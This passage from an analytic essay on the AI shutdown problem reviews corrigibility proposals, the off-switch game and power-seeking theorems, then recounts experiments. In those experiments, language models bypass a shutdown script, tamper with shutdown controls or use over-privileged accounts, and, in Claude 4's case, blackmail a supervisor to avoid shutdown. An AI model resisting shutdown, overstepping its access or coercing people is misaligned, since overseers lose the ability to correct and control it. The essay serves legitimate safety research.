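2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any helpers or successors it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If somebody has pressed it, a second utility function replaces the agent's normal one and rewards it for shutting down. It is hard to decide how large that reward should be. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%.

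| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent tries to stop people from pressing the button when the reward is 4, but has an incentive to get someone to press it when the reward is 20. The second fault may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

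A reward of 10 works here, but only while normal work is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can suddenly do much more, it has a reason to guard the button again. Soares and colleagues therefore added a correction, based on Armstrong's method, that changes with the agent's first action *a*. Writing *N* for the normal utility function and *S* for the shutdown function, the correction is

$$f(a) = E[N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

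After a press, the agent receives *S* plus a correction, *f*(*a*). The first term of the correction adds the utility the agent would have expected from its normal work if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button. "Corrigibility" proves that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any normal work merely to change the chance of a press.

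But the agent fails the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for heavy building machinery. If the machines ignore the shutdown button, the project is worth 100, but pressing the button while they are running would score −1,000,000 on the shutdown function. Making them obey the button lowers the project's value to 99. The correction cancels everything in the shutdown function, including the loss of a million, so the agent compares 100 with 99 and leaves the safeguard out.

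The agent can also gain by what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to causing damage after bad news so that people would press the button.

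Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the compensation might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the machinery seemed harder, because an agent that acts exactly as if nobody will press the button has no reason to spend anything on preparing for a press. They also did not want to add penalties for deception, which would give the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalties did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

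Thornley regards the shutdown problem as an engineering problem, but one that decision theorists should study. Designers might, for example, train an agent to have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. Such an agent would care about doing its work well whether its run was long or short, but would not give up anything to change the length. Goldstein (2024) proposes the opposite in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would use its freedom to switch itself off. This deliberately breaks the third requirement. Goldstein accepts that the AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

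None of this proves that an ordinary agent would resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues took that from Omohundro and tried to design around it.

### Regions the agent does not care about

A year later, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI made the first attempt at a proof. They modelled an agent in a universe divided into separate regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of those values. It divides its resources among the regions, and having more resources allows it to do more. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

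The proof depends on a "cheap lunch", a plan that may need resources to start but returns everything it uses and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than was used to make it. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, and its best plan elsewhere is worth 100 without that region's resources. If a cheap lunch in that region would provide the resources for a plan worth 130, every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

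The agent will still interfere if it cares a little about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most 20 to the agent, the gain of 30 outweighs it. If the difference is worth 50, the theorem no longer applies.

A toy example shows that even an agent that cares about the people's region may not leave it alone. In the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but may value them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it does not care about the people's region, it burns nearly all of it to make 1s elsewhere, as long as there are enough 0s to change. If it does care, it turns some of the region into 1s and burns almost everything else, so people who liked the original pattern still lose it.

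Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave people alone. They replied that abundant energy elsewhere is no reason to leave Earth's unused, unless taking it uses more than it yields. They estimated that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million in living matter. This is a good answer for an agent that can work everywhere at once and cares only about the final result, but a real agent might have to choose where to send its first machines and could lose something by waiting.

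The model barely covers survival because the agent stands outside the modelled universe and so cannot be destroyed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that they could represent self-preservation "only crudely", for example by letting certain states of a region take away all the agent's useful actions. The agent would then avoid those states whenever it had a better use for its actions. This restates the informal argument and takes as a premise that staying on is useful.

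### A robot that lets people decide

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot wants whatever a certain person wants but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its proposed action would be worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. If the person always judges correctly, the three choices have these values:

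$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

$$\text{switch itself off: } 0$$

$$\text{defer: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot does best by deferring to the person, because the person will stop it only when its action would be bad. It does not need a rule about obedience, since the person's decision gives it useful information about the action. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 would have had a similar reason to listen when its programmers objected.

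But people make mistakes. Suppose the person has a probability *e* of making the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 6 - 14e$$

With a 10% chance of error, the expected value of deferring is 4.6, so the robot should still defer. If the chance is above about 43%, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is not resistance to shutdown.

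The outcome changes if the robot is more confident. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is good. Acting is then worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the robot should disable its switch and act if the person errs more than about 18% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good should do so if there is any chance that the person is wrong.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies a robot that cannot always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first tells the robot something about their preferences. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then uncertainty may not be enough, as in the 90% case.

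The year before the off-switch game appeared, Soares and colleagues objected to relying on this kind of uncertainty. They imagined an AI designed to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, without knowing what produces it. It would be open to evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because their objection is not evidence about which drug is more satisfying. The robot in the game avoids this fault because its goal is whatever the person really wants, but the game does not show how to build such a robot.

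Still, the game is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent with a goal will resist being switched off. A theorem about self-preservation therefore has to be about most goals and include a definition of "most".

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues supplied a definition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. They kept the environment fixed and asked what the best policies for different rewards would have in common.

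Suppose an agent can move from its starting point to any of four states, and will stay in the one it chooses. One state is shutdown, and the agent keeps running in the other three. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. If someone draws the rewards at random, in the same way for all four states, each state is equally likely to have the highest, ignoring ties. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases.

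The proof does not need a random draw. It starts with any set of rewards for which shutdown is best and swaps the reward for shutdown with each of the other rewards.

| Shutdown | A | B | C | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | C |

There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. Shutdown is best in six of them, so for every arrangement that favours shutdown, three do not. The same is true for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such set of rearrangements, at least as many support it as oppose it.

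"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the argument to Pac-Man, replacing the game's usual score with rewards that depend on what the screen shows. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one fixed screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other states. Under most reward functions, the best strategy is therefore to stay alive, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with winning at Pac-Man.

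The theorem covers only where an agent ends up. A robot will tend not to settle on one particular spot in a room, but it may cross that spot on the way to another. It cannot leave shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve many different goals. For a state *s*, it is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

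Here *R* is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and *V\** is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. Later rewards count for less, and the discount rate *γ* sets how much less. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there and cannot change it, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

If rewards are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a machine that is off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it will ever be in. A machine that can choose freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With three such states, its power is 3/4. Staying on therefore "seeks power" in this sense, though the formula does not measure power over people. Turner and colleagues also found an environment in which seeking power is a detour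 for most reward functions, so the best action does not always lead to the more powerful position.

### What counts as one state?

In the example with four states, the agent avoids A in three quarters of cases, just as it avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to any single state in which an agent could settle, and the proof has no premise about survival. The agent usually avoids shutdown only because shutdown is one of several states where it could end up.

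In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this to build a case that is awkward for the theorem. The case replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and A, B and C are still available, then by the same counting the machine goes to Dreamland in 97% of cases.

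One could accept this result, but then designers could prevent most resistance to shutdown by offering machines a large enough Dreamland. Or one could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting of outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive.

The reply still seems right. The theorem depends on which states are counted separately, and two states should be only if the goals people are worried about might distinguish between them. Many goals distinguish a world full of paperclips from one in which somebody has cured cancer, but hardly any distinguish one imaginary sheep from the next. It is therefore reasonable to count many states for a running machine and few for one that is off, but this relies on a judgement about which goals AIs might have, which can't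 be derived from the mathematics.

### Nobody draws a goal at random

Turner and colleagues themselves raised the most obvious doubt about their result. They gave equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although some are more likely than others, and AI designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also proved their results only for optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, though they expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when this would happen.

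Thorstad illustrates the point about likelihood by assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would rob her, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of ways of arranging the values that favour crime, without making crime any more likely. Likewise, an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training may be unlikely to end up with rearranged values.

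In 2010, Goertzel had made much the same objection to arguments about "most minds". The objection is correct, so evidence about a particular AI has to come from how people train it. But it does not show that training will produce an AI that accepts shutdown, and Thorstad has no independent proof that it will.

Researchers later tried to connect the theorem to training. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two further steps. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal for the argument to work, as long as changing its goal can redirect its choices. Suppose a clumsy agent goes to the best of the four states 70% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Averaged over the 24 arrangements, it still shuts down only a quarter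 of the time. The argument does not apply to a machine that shuts down on command whatever its goal, because changing the goal would not redirect it.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered all the goals that would have led an agent to behave as it did in training. These goals may differ in how much they value situations the agent has never met. They argued that an agent that learns one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Assuming that the goal fits the agent's training is more realistic than drawing it from all possible goals, but the argument still needs an assumption about which of the compatible goals training is likely to produce.

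Turner had become more cautious by then, arguing in a 2022 essay that reward shapes what a trained system learns but is not necessarily what the system tries to get. If so, a theorem about the best way to earn a reward may not describe a system trained with that reward. *The Veto Variable* concludes that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in the settings where they can currently do so. That is fair for the settings it names, but they are idealised models and small simulated worlds. The paper also notes the general caution about inferring what trained systems will do from what optimal ones would do.

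### Random desires without a survival instinct

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws the desires of an agent, Sia, at random and reaches a different conclusion about survival. Each possible world gets a value that is independent of all the others. The description of a world includes what Sia does in it, so Sia may care about its own actions as well as their results. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one is its own destruction.

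Gallow does find some biases when there are more than two acts or when more decisions follow. Sia tends to keep its desires, and to prefer acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. The bias against chance arises because a gamble's value is an average over several possible worlds and is usually middling, whereas an act with a certain result may be very good or very bad. Acts with a certain result are therefore more often either the best or the worst available.

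The preference for later choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if Sia's desires are random, it will probably play.

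This shows that the option with more later choices is not always the one in which an agent survives. But it relies on a safe option that leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. A machine that stays on usually has more decisions ahead than one that is off, so the preference for later choices usually favours staying on. In a reply to readers of a draft, Gallow pointed out that plans with more choices also tend to be less predictable. The two biases then oppose each other, and Gallow did not know which would be stronger.

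It also matters that Gallow's model treats the values an agent gives to different possible worlds as independent of each other. A paperclip maximiser values a world with 1,001 paperclips slightly more than one with 1,000, and it always prefers more. Random desires of the kind in Gallow's model are hardly ever goals that an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree, which are the goals for which resources and extra time are most useful. Gallow is right that the convergence thesis needs assumptions about desires, but people are much more likely to give a machine a goal like making paperclips than a separate random value for every possible world.

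### What staying on adds

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier statement of the criticism in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the "lotteries" it can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. An agent gains power if it can choose from new lotteries as well as all the ones it had before.

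The argument for survival is that a machine usually has more options if it stays on. A machine that is off can do nothing, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. If it stays on, it can still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually get others too. Staying on is therefore never worse, and for some goals it is better. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to choose the larger set of lotteries. The proof assumes that the draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

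A second result is stronger. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with a probability of one third if the machine is off. If it is on, it can move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the machine values all three equally, it will choose to stay on, because it can then make a better outcome more likely. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, being off has an expected value of 0.5 and staying on has an expected value of 0.55. It would therefore stay on even if doing so carried up to about a 9% chance of guaranteeing the worst outcome.

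This is the closest any of these models comes to proving self-preservation, and the second result does not depend on what most goals are like. But it assumes that a machine can bring about, by doing nothing, whatever would happen if it were off, which Tarsney calls a "modicum of idealization". This assumption fails for the chess program with a stronger replacement, because its side has a 90% chance of winning only if the operators switch the program off. The program cannot produce that chance by staying on and doing nothing. The assumption also fails for an agent that wants to be off, or one whose mere presence provokes others to attack.

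Philosophers also disagree about what it means for an act to promote a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of this. On one common view, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Staying on promotes the chess program's goal compared with forfeiting, but hinders it compared with letting the replacement play.

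Tarsney also shows that having more options after an action doesn't always make an agent more likely to choose it. Suppose an agent can go up, which gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or go down and then choose between two lotteries. One lottery gives the same outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more options, but an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down. If the agent's preferences are random, it is equally likely to go up or down.

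Most real decisions open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney concludes that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without already knowing something about its goal. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that much power it could bring about almost any outcome, so it would lose very little by taking it, whatever its goal.

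Thorstad's remaining objection is that an AI may have a reason to stay on and still not harm anyone to do so. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' results concern avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a premise about AIs seeking enough power to disempower humanity. This is a fair criticism of the argument for catastrophe, but it does not weaken the claim about survival. How hard a machine would resist depends on how much it expects to gain by staying on and what else it values. If the machine that values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 could shift only a tenth of a percentage point of probability, it would accept a risk of about 0.2% to stay on, instead of 9%.

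## Which objections were answered, and which were forgotten?

In September 1996, Forste wrote that in a mind with many projects, an urge to destroy civilisation would interfere with most of the others. Thorstad (2026) develops a similar argument more carefully in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many goals, and resisting shutdown may help it achieve one but harm others. Suppose an AI values finishing its work at 10 and respecting its operators' wishes at 30. If resisting shutdown raises its chance of finishing from zero to 90%, it gains 9 and loses 30, so it should let them switch it off.

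Thorstad seems to have reached this conclusion independently. Some other objections from the mailing lists and blogs also had to be made twice. Others received good answers or became assumptions that later writers mention in passing.

| Objection | Earliest statement found | Reply | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wants nothing unless someone programs it to | Harris, September 1998 | Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Answered for subgoals, though it still counts against a survival instinct |
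| A successor can serve the goal | Yudkowsky, August 1999 | The agent must be confident that the successor shares its goal | Absorbed by Bostrom as an exception |
| Cooperation pays | Forste, August 1996 | Only while people are useful or can punish the AI (Clemmensen, 1996; Fox and Shulman, 2010) | Answered for an AI much more powerful than people |
| Goals drift | Sandberg, August 1996 | An agent judges changes by its present goals (Samael, 1998) | Absorbed as the assumption that the agent foresees what a change will do |
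| Minds are not goal stacks | Yudkowsky, February 1999; Loosemore, from 2006 | A consistent agent acts as if it had a utility function (Omohundro, 2007) | Dropped from the formal models, though language models have made it relevant again |
| Selection acts regardless of goals | Hanson, by 1998; Bostrom, February 1999 | AIs could check their copies (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Dropped from the papers on convergence, then revived by Hendrycks in 2023 |
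| Tools need not pursue anything | Karnofsky, May 2012 | A powerful search may start to behave like an agent (Bostrom, 2014) | Partly answered |

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that an agent knows how a change will affect its later choices. Goertzel's whole argument about drift was that real AIs would not know this, but readers can miss his objection because the assumption looks like a technical condition.

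The successor objection is easy to overlook for a similar reason. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent someone else from pressing it. Under certain assumptions about its preferences, the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and will press the button if it prefers what happens when it is off. The chess program with a stronger replacement would therefore press the button. The theorem predicts that most agents will resist shutdown only if we also assume that most agents can do more for their goals by staying on.

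Karnofsky's objection became a question about design. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ended MIRI's 2016 paper by asking whether researchers were trying to build powerful agents that maximise a goal, or tools with too little autonomy for dangerous subgoals to arise.

### Do the formal papers cite the lists?

None of the four usual references for instrumental convergence and its mathematics appears to cite a message from the Extropians list or SL4. Omohundro's 2008 paper relies on economists instead. Bostrom's 2012 paper cites three works by Omohundro, a manuscript by Shulman, and a book chapter and a conference paper by Yudkowsky. Its source closest to the lists is a magazine article by Chislenko.

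The earliest of the 23 references in MIRI's paper is from 1956, when the economist Herbert Simon described agents that settle for a good enough result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser's 2008 paper and a 2007 book by J. Storrs Hall for the view that cooperation will make AIs ethical. Hall expected powerful AIs to behave well for the sake of trade, and Forste had made a similar case more than a decade earlier. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Turner and colleagues, who published the conference version of their paper in 2021, build on Omohundro, Bostrom, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

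This does not show that the authors had forgotten the lists. Bostrom had invented RatioBot himself, and people seldom cite their own e-mails. Several exceptions in his paper resemble cases he had discussed in 1999. The arguments therefore survived, but readers of the papers could not tell where they came from. Forgetting better explains cases where someone had to work out an old argument again, as Thorstad did with Forste's.

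### Why did the posts drop out of sight?

In 2012, Dai noticed that the site hosting the Extropians archive blocked search engines from indexing it, so none of the posts appeared on Google. He made a copy that search engines could index. Before then, an outsider would have had trouble finding the posts, but Bostrom had been a subscriber and did not need a search engine to find them. The 2016 and 2021 papers came out after Dai made the copy, and they do not cite the posts either.

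The closure of SL4 came too late to explain much about which objections were forgotten. In March 2011, three years after Omohundro's paper, someone proposed formally closing the list. A LessWrong member had no objection to stopping new posts but asked for the archive to stay online so that people could keep linking to individual messages. The same member complained that Dai's writing was hard to find because he had spread it over five forums. Such scattering probably made old arguments harder to find than the closure of any one list did.

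The move from mailing lists to papers explains the evidence better, since researchers writing papers prefer to cite other papers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could easily have found *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky called survival a convergent subgoal in 2001, because their institute had published it. They cited his 2011 conference paper instead.

Once a few papers became the standard references, later authors had little reason to look further back. Thorstad attributes the argument from instrumental convergence to Omohundro, Bostrom, and Soares and colleagues, and refers readers to recent papers by three critics, Gallow, Sharadin and Southan. A reader who traces the argument through those references will probably stop at 2008, and may think that philosophers began to object only in the 2020s.

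There was also little interest in the history. When lukeprog published his timeline, Dai doubted that it had been worth the time, because knowing who first had an idea did not help much in deciding what to do about AI. lukeprog answered that history could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. He added that there had also been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not seen elsewhere, but he had not found one. But his timeline stops in 1993, before the public archive begins, so it did not test whether the lists contained such an idea.

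Forgetting can happen without any of these causes. In February 2002, when the list was active and its archive was public, Yudkowsky was already complaining that people were asking the same questions they had asked in 1999.

### Do computers want anything?

Harris's objection has returned in almost the same words. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but doubts that people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, from the narrow targets programmers give software. He writes that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

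Boudry is right about an idle machine, but people who use an AI give it tasks. MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) makes this reply by treating wanting as a kind of behaviour. A system that can finish a long task has to keep returning to it after setbacks, and that is already a kind of wanting in this sense. The post calls this point almost tautological. It follows that a capable agent will act as if it wanted to finish its task, but not that it wants anything once the task is over.

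Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) gives the most developed modern version of the objection. He argues that training rewards a model for good work, not for continuing to exist, and so produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. One application may also run dozens of models for a few moments each, which makes it unclear what would be preserving itself.

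Drexler allows for one complication, the "mimicry channel". Language models learn from text by and about people, who want to live and often want power, and the models can reproduce these patterns when the context suggests them. He expects such learned behaviour to be easier to change than a basic drive. He also points out that Bostrom's thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, a condition many people leave out when they cite it.

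In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version he concedes that arguments from instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions", and denies only that survival drives like those of organisms will appear by default. In a footnote kept from the first version, he also accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people or the pursuit of profit could give a system goals. His remaining disagreement with Clemmensen and Omohundro is mostly about what people will build rather than the subgoal argument itself.

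Drexler wants people to organise AI like a large company. Some systems would draw up plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out limited tasks, and others would monitor the results. He thinks his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only to show that some designs do not. But Bostrom claimed only that many agents, though not all, would share certain subgoals. A safe design also protects people only if everyone who could build a dangerous system uses it. If nine companies adopt Drexler's arrangement and a tenth gives an agent an open-ended goal and access to money, the subgoal argument still applies to that agent.

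Keith Henson forwarded the essay to the Extropians' current chat list and a related one. John K Clark, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2002 that an AI must be hardwired to value its existence, replied the next day. Clark was surprised that Drexler still held this view when AIs had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. This time he gave the subgoal argument, adding that perhaps nobody would ever turn the AI back on.

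Clark still rejected fixed goals. He claimed that Alan Turing had proved that a mind with an unalterable top goal could not work, because it might get caught in an infinite loop, and he suggested that evolution had invented boredom as a way out. Turing actually proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will finish. A machine whose only goal is to prove a theorem needs something like boredom with its methods, but it can abandon one approach after a thousand hours for another that looks more promising without giving up its goal.

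Another subscriber, Brent Allsop, thought it self-evident that existing is better than not existing, and concluded that a sufficiently intelligent computer would prefer not to be shut off. This is close to what den Otter wrote in February 1999, and Yudkowsky's example of the raider whose best choice is to die is still a good answer to it.

### Finishing a task

By 2025 researchers were testing whether language models avoid shutdown, so Drexler and Clark could both appeal to experiments. A model might avoid shutdown in order to finish a task, in which case survival is a subgoal. It might also be imitating people or fictional machines that want to live. Or it might have a general drive to keep running regardless of its task, in which case survival is an instinct or a final goal.

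The best-known tests are by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. In May 2025, Import AI reported Palisade's first results, in which some OpenAI models avoided shutdown without being prompted to. Thorstad describes the full study, in which thirteen leading models solved a series of maths problems. A model received each problem by running a small program. Partway through, the model was told that running the program again would start a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

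The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow it reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that they should comply even if it interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. An instruction with priority over "literally any other instruction" brought Grok 4 down to 2%. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports rates up to 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere, so the results probably depend a good deal on the instruction's wording and placement.

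Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the researchers ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a response as a failure unless the model immediately requested the next problem. Even a harmless look at the files counted as a failure, so their figures are not comparable with Palisade's.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
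|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but it will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below about 0.3%. The clearer instructions also worked every time in 500 runs with o3 and o4-mini. In another test, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied.

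These results fit survival as a subgoal much better than they fit a strong survival instinct. A model that valued its existence for its own sake would lose as much by being shut down after the maths as during it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected an AI whose goal needs to be achieved only once to stop trying to survive after it succeeds, and the models that had submitted their answers behaved this way.

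Gemini's written reasoning suggests another explanation, though. In a third of the failures without an advance warning, and in 89% of the far fewer failures with one, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats bypassing the shutdown as the puzzle is not pursuing self-preservation, even as a subgoal.

In the discussion below the analysis, one commenter objected to the explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. The commenter argued that the models may have seen that staying on would help them but given more weight to an explicit order. Nobody can write an order in advance against every harmful subgoal, the commenter added, and longer and harder training tasks would probably strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing "narrow" convergence, in which shutdown would prevent a particular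 task, from a general tendency to self-preservation produced by training. The researcher thought narrow convergence and obedience to instructions explained everything they had seen.

The commenter answered that an AI that works out the value of staying on anew in every session is about as dangerous as one with a standing drive. That is true of an AI that ignores its instructions. But if the goal comes from the instructions, people can also use them to set limits, as the change from 7% to 100% shows. The subgoal argument has always concerned the narrow kind, since it starts from whatever goal the agent has. Researchers at Palisade and Google DeepMind agree that the models were mainly trying to complete their task, not to survive.

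Thorstad's other reasons for caution are that the maths test involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of a single task, and that the problem lay largely with one model. The last reason holds only when the models were told to comply, because without that instruction three models resisted nearly every time.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a wider range of tasks that resemble ordinary office work. In one, an agent has to submit some analyses before its computer is decommissioned. It can ask for an extension or take a shortcut by tampering with the shutdown controls. In others, the shortcut is to take credits from another team or use an account with more privileges than its own. Ten models attempted seven such tasks under eight conditions, three times each, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted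 for 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in 29 of their 1,344 runs, or about 2.2%.

Blocking the permitted way of finishing the task had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This again suggests that models take such shortcuts mostly to get the work done. However, only some of the tasks involve shutdown, so 5.1% is not how often models resist being switched off.

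### Imitating people

Imitation is harder to rule out. In the experiment Clark evidently had in mind, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional e-mails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A capable agent might do this so that it could finish its work, but a model might also do it because it recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, a test that resembles role-play may show only that a model is imitating a fictional character.

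Questionnaires have the same weakness. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals and that more training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. In the paper's own experiment, from September 2026, a very small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the researchers try to shift its choices by altering its internal activity. They treat a preference for KEEP as avoidance of shutdown, but not as evidence of a motive.

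*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a test that comes closer to separating self-interest from good judgement. According to *Existential Indifference*, a model has to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. In one version the model is the software already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. It shows bias if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement. The model has no unfinished task to protect, so this double standard is better evidence than the maths test that it favours itself. Many people apply the same double standard when their own jobs are at stake, though, so a model could have learned it from them.

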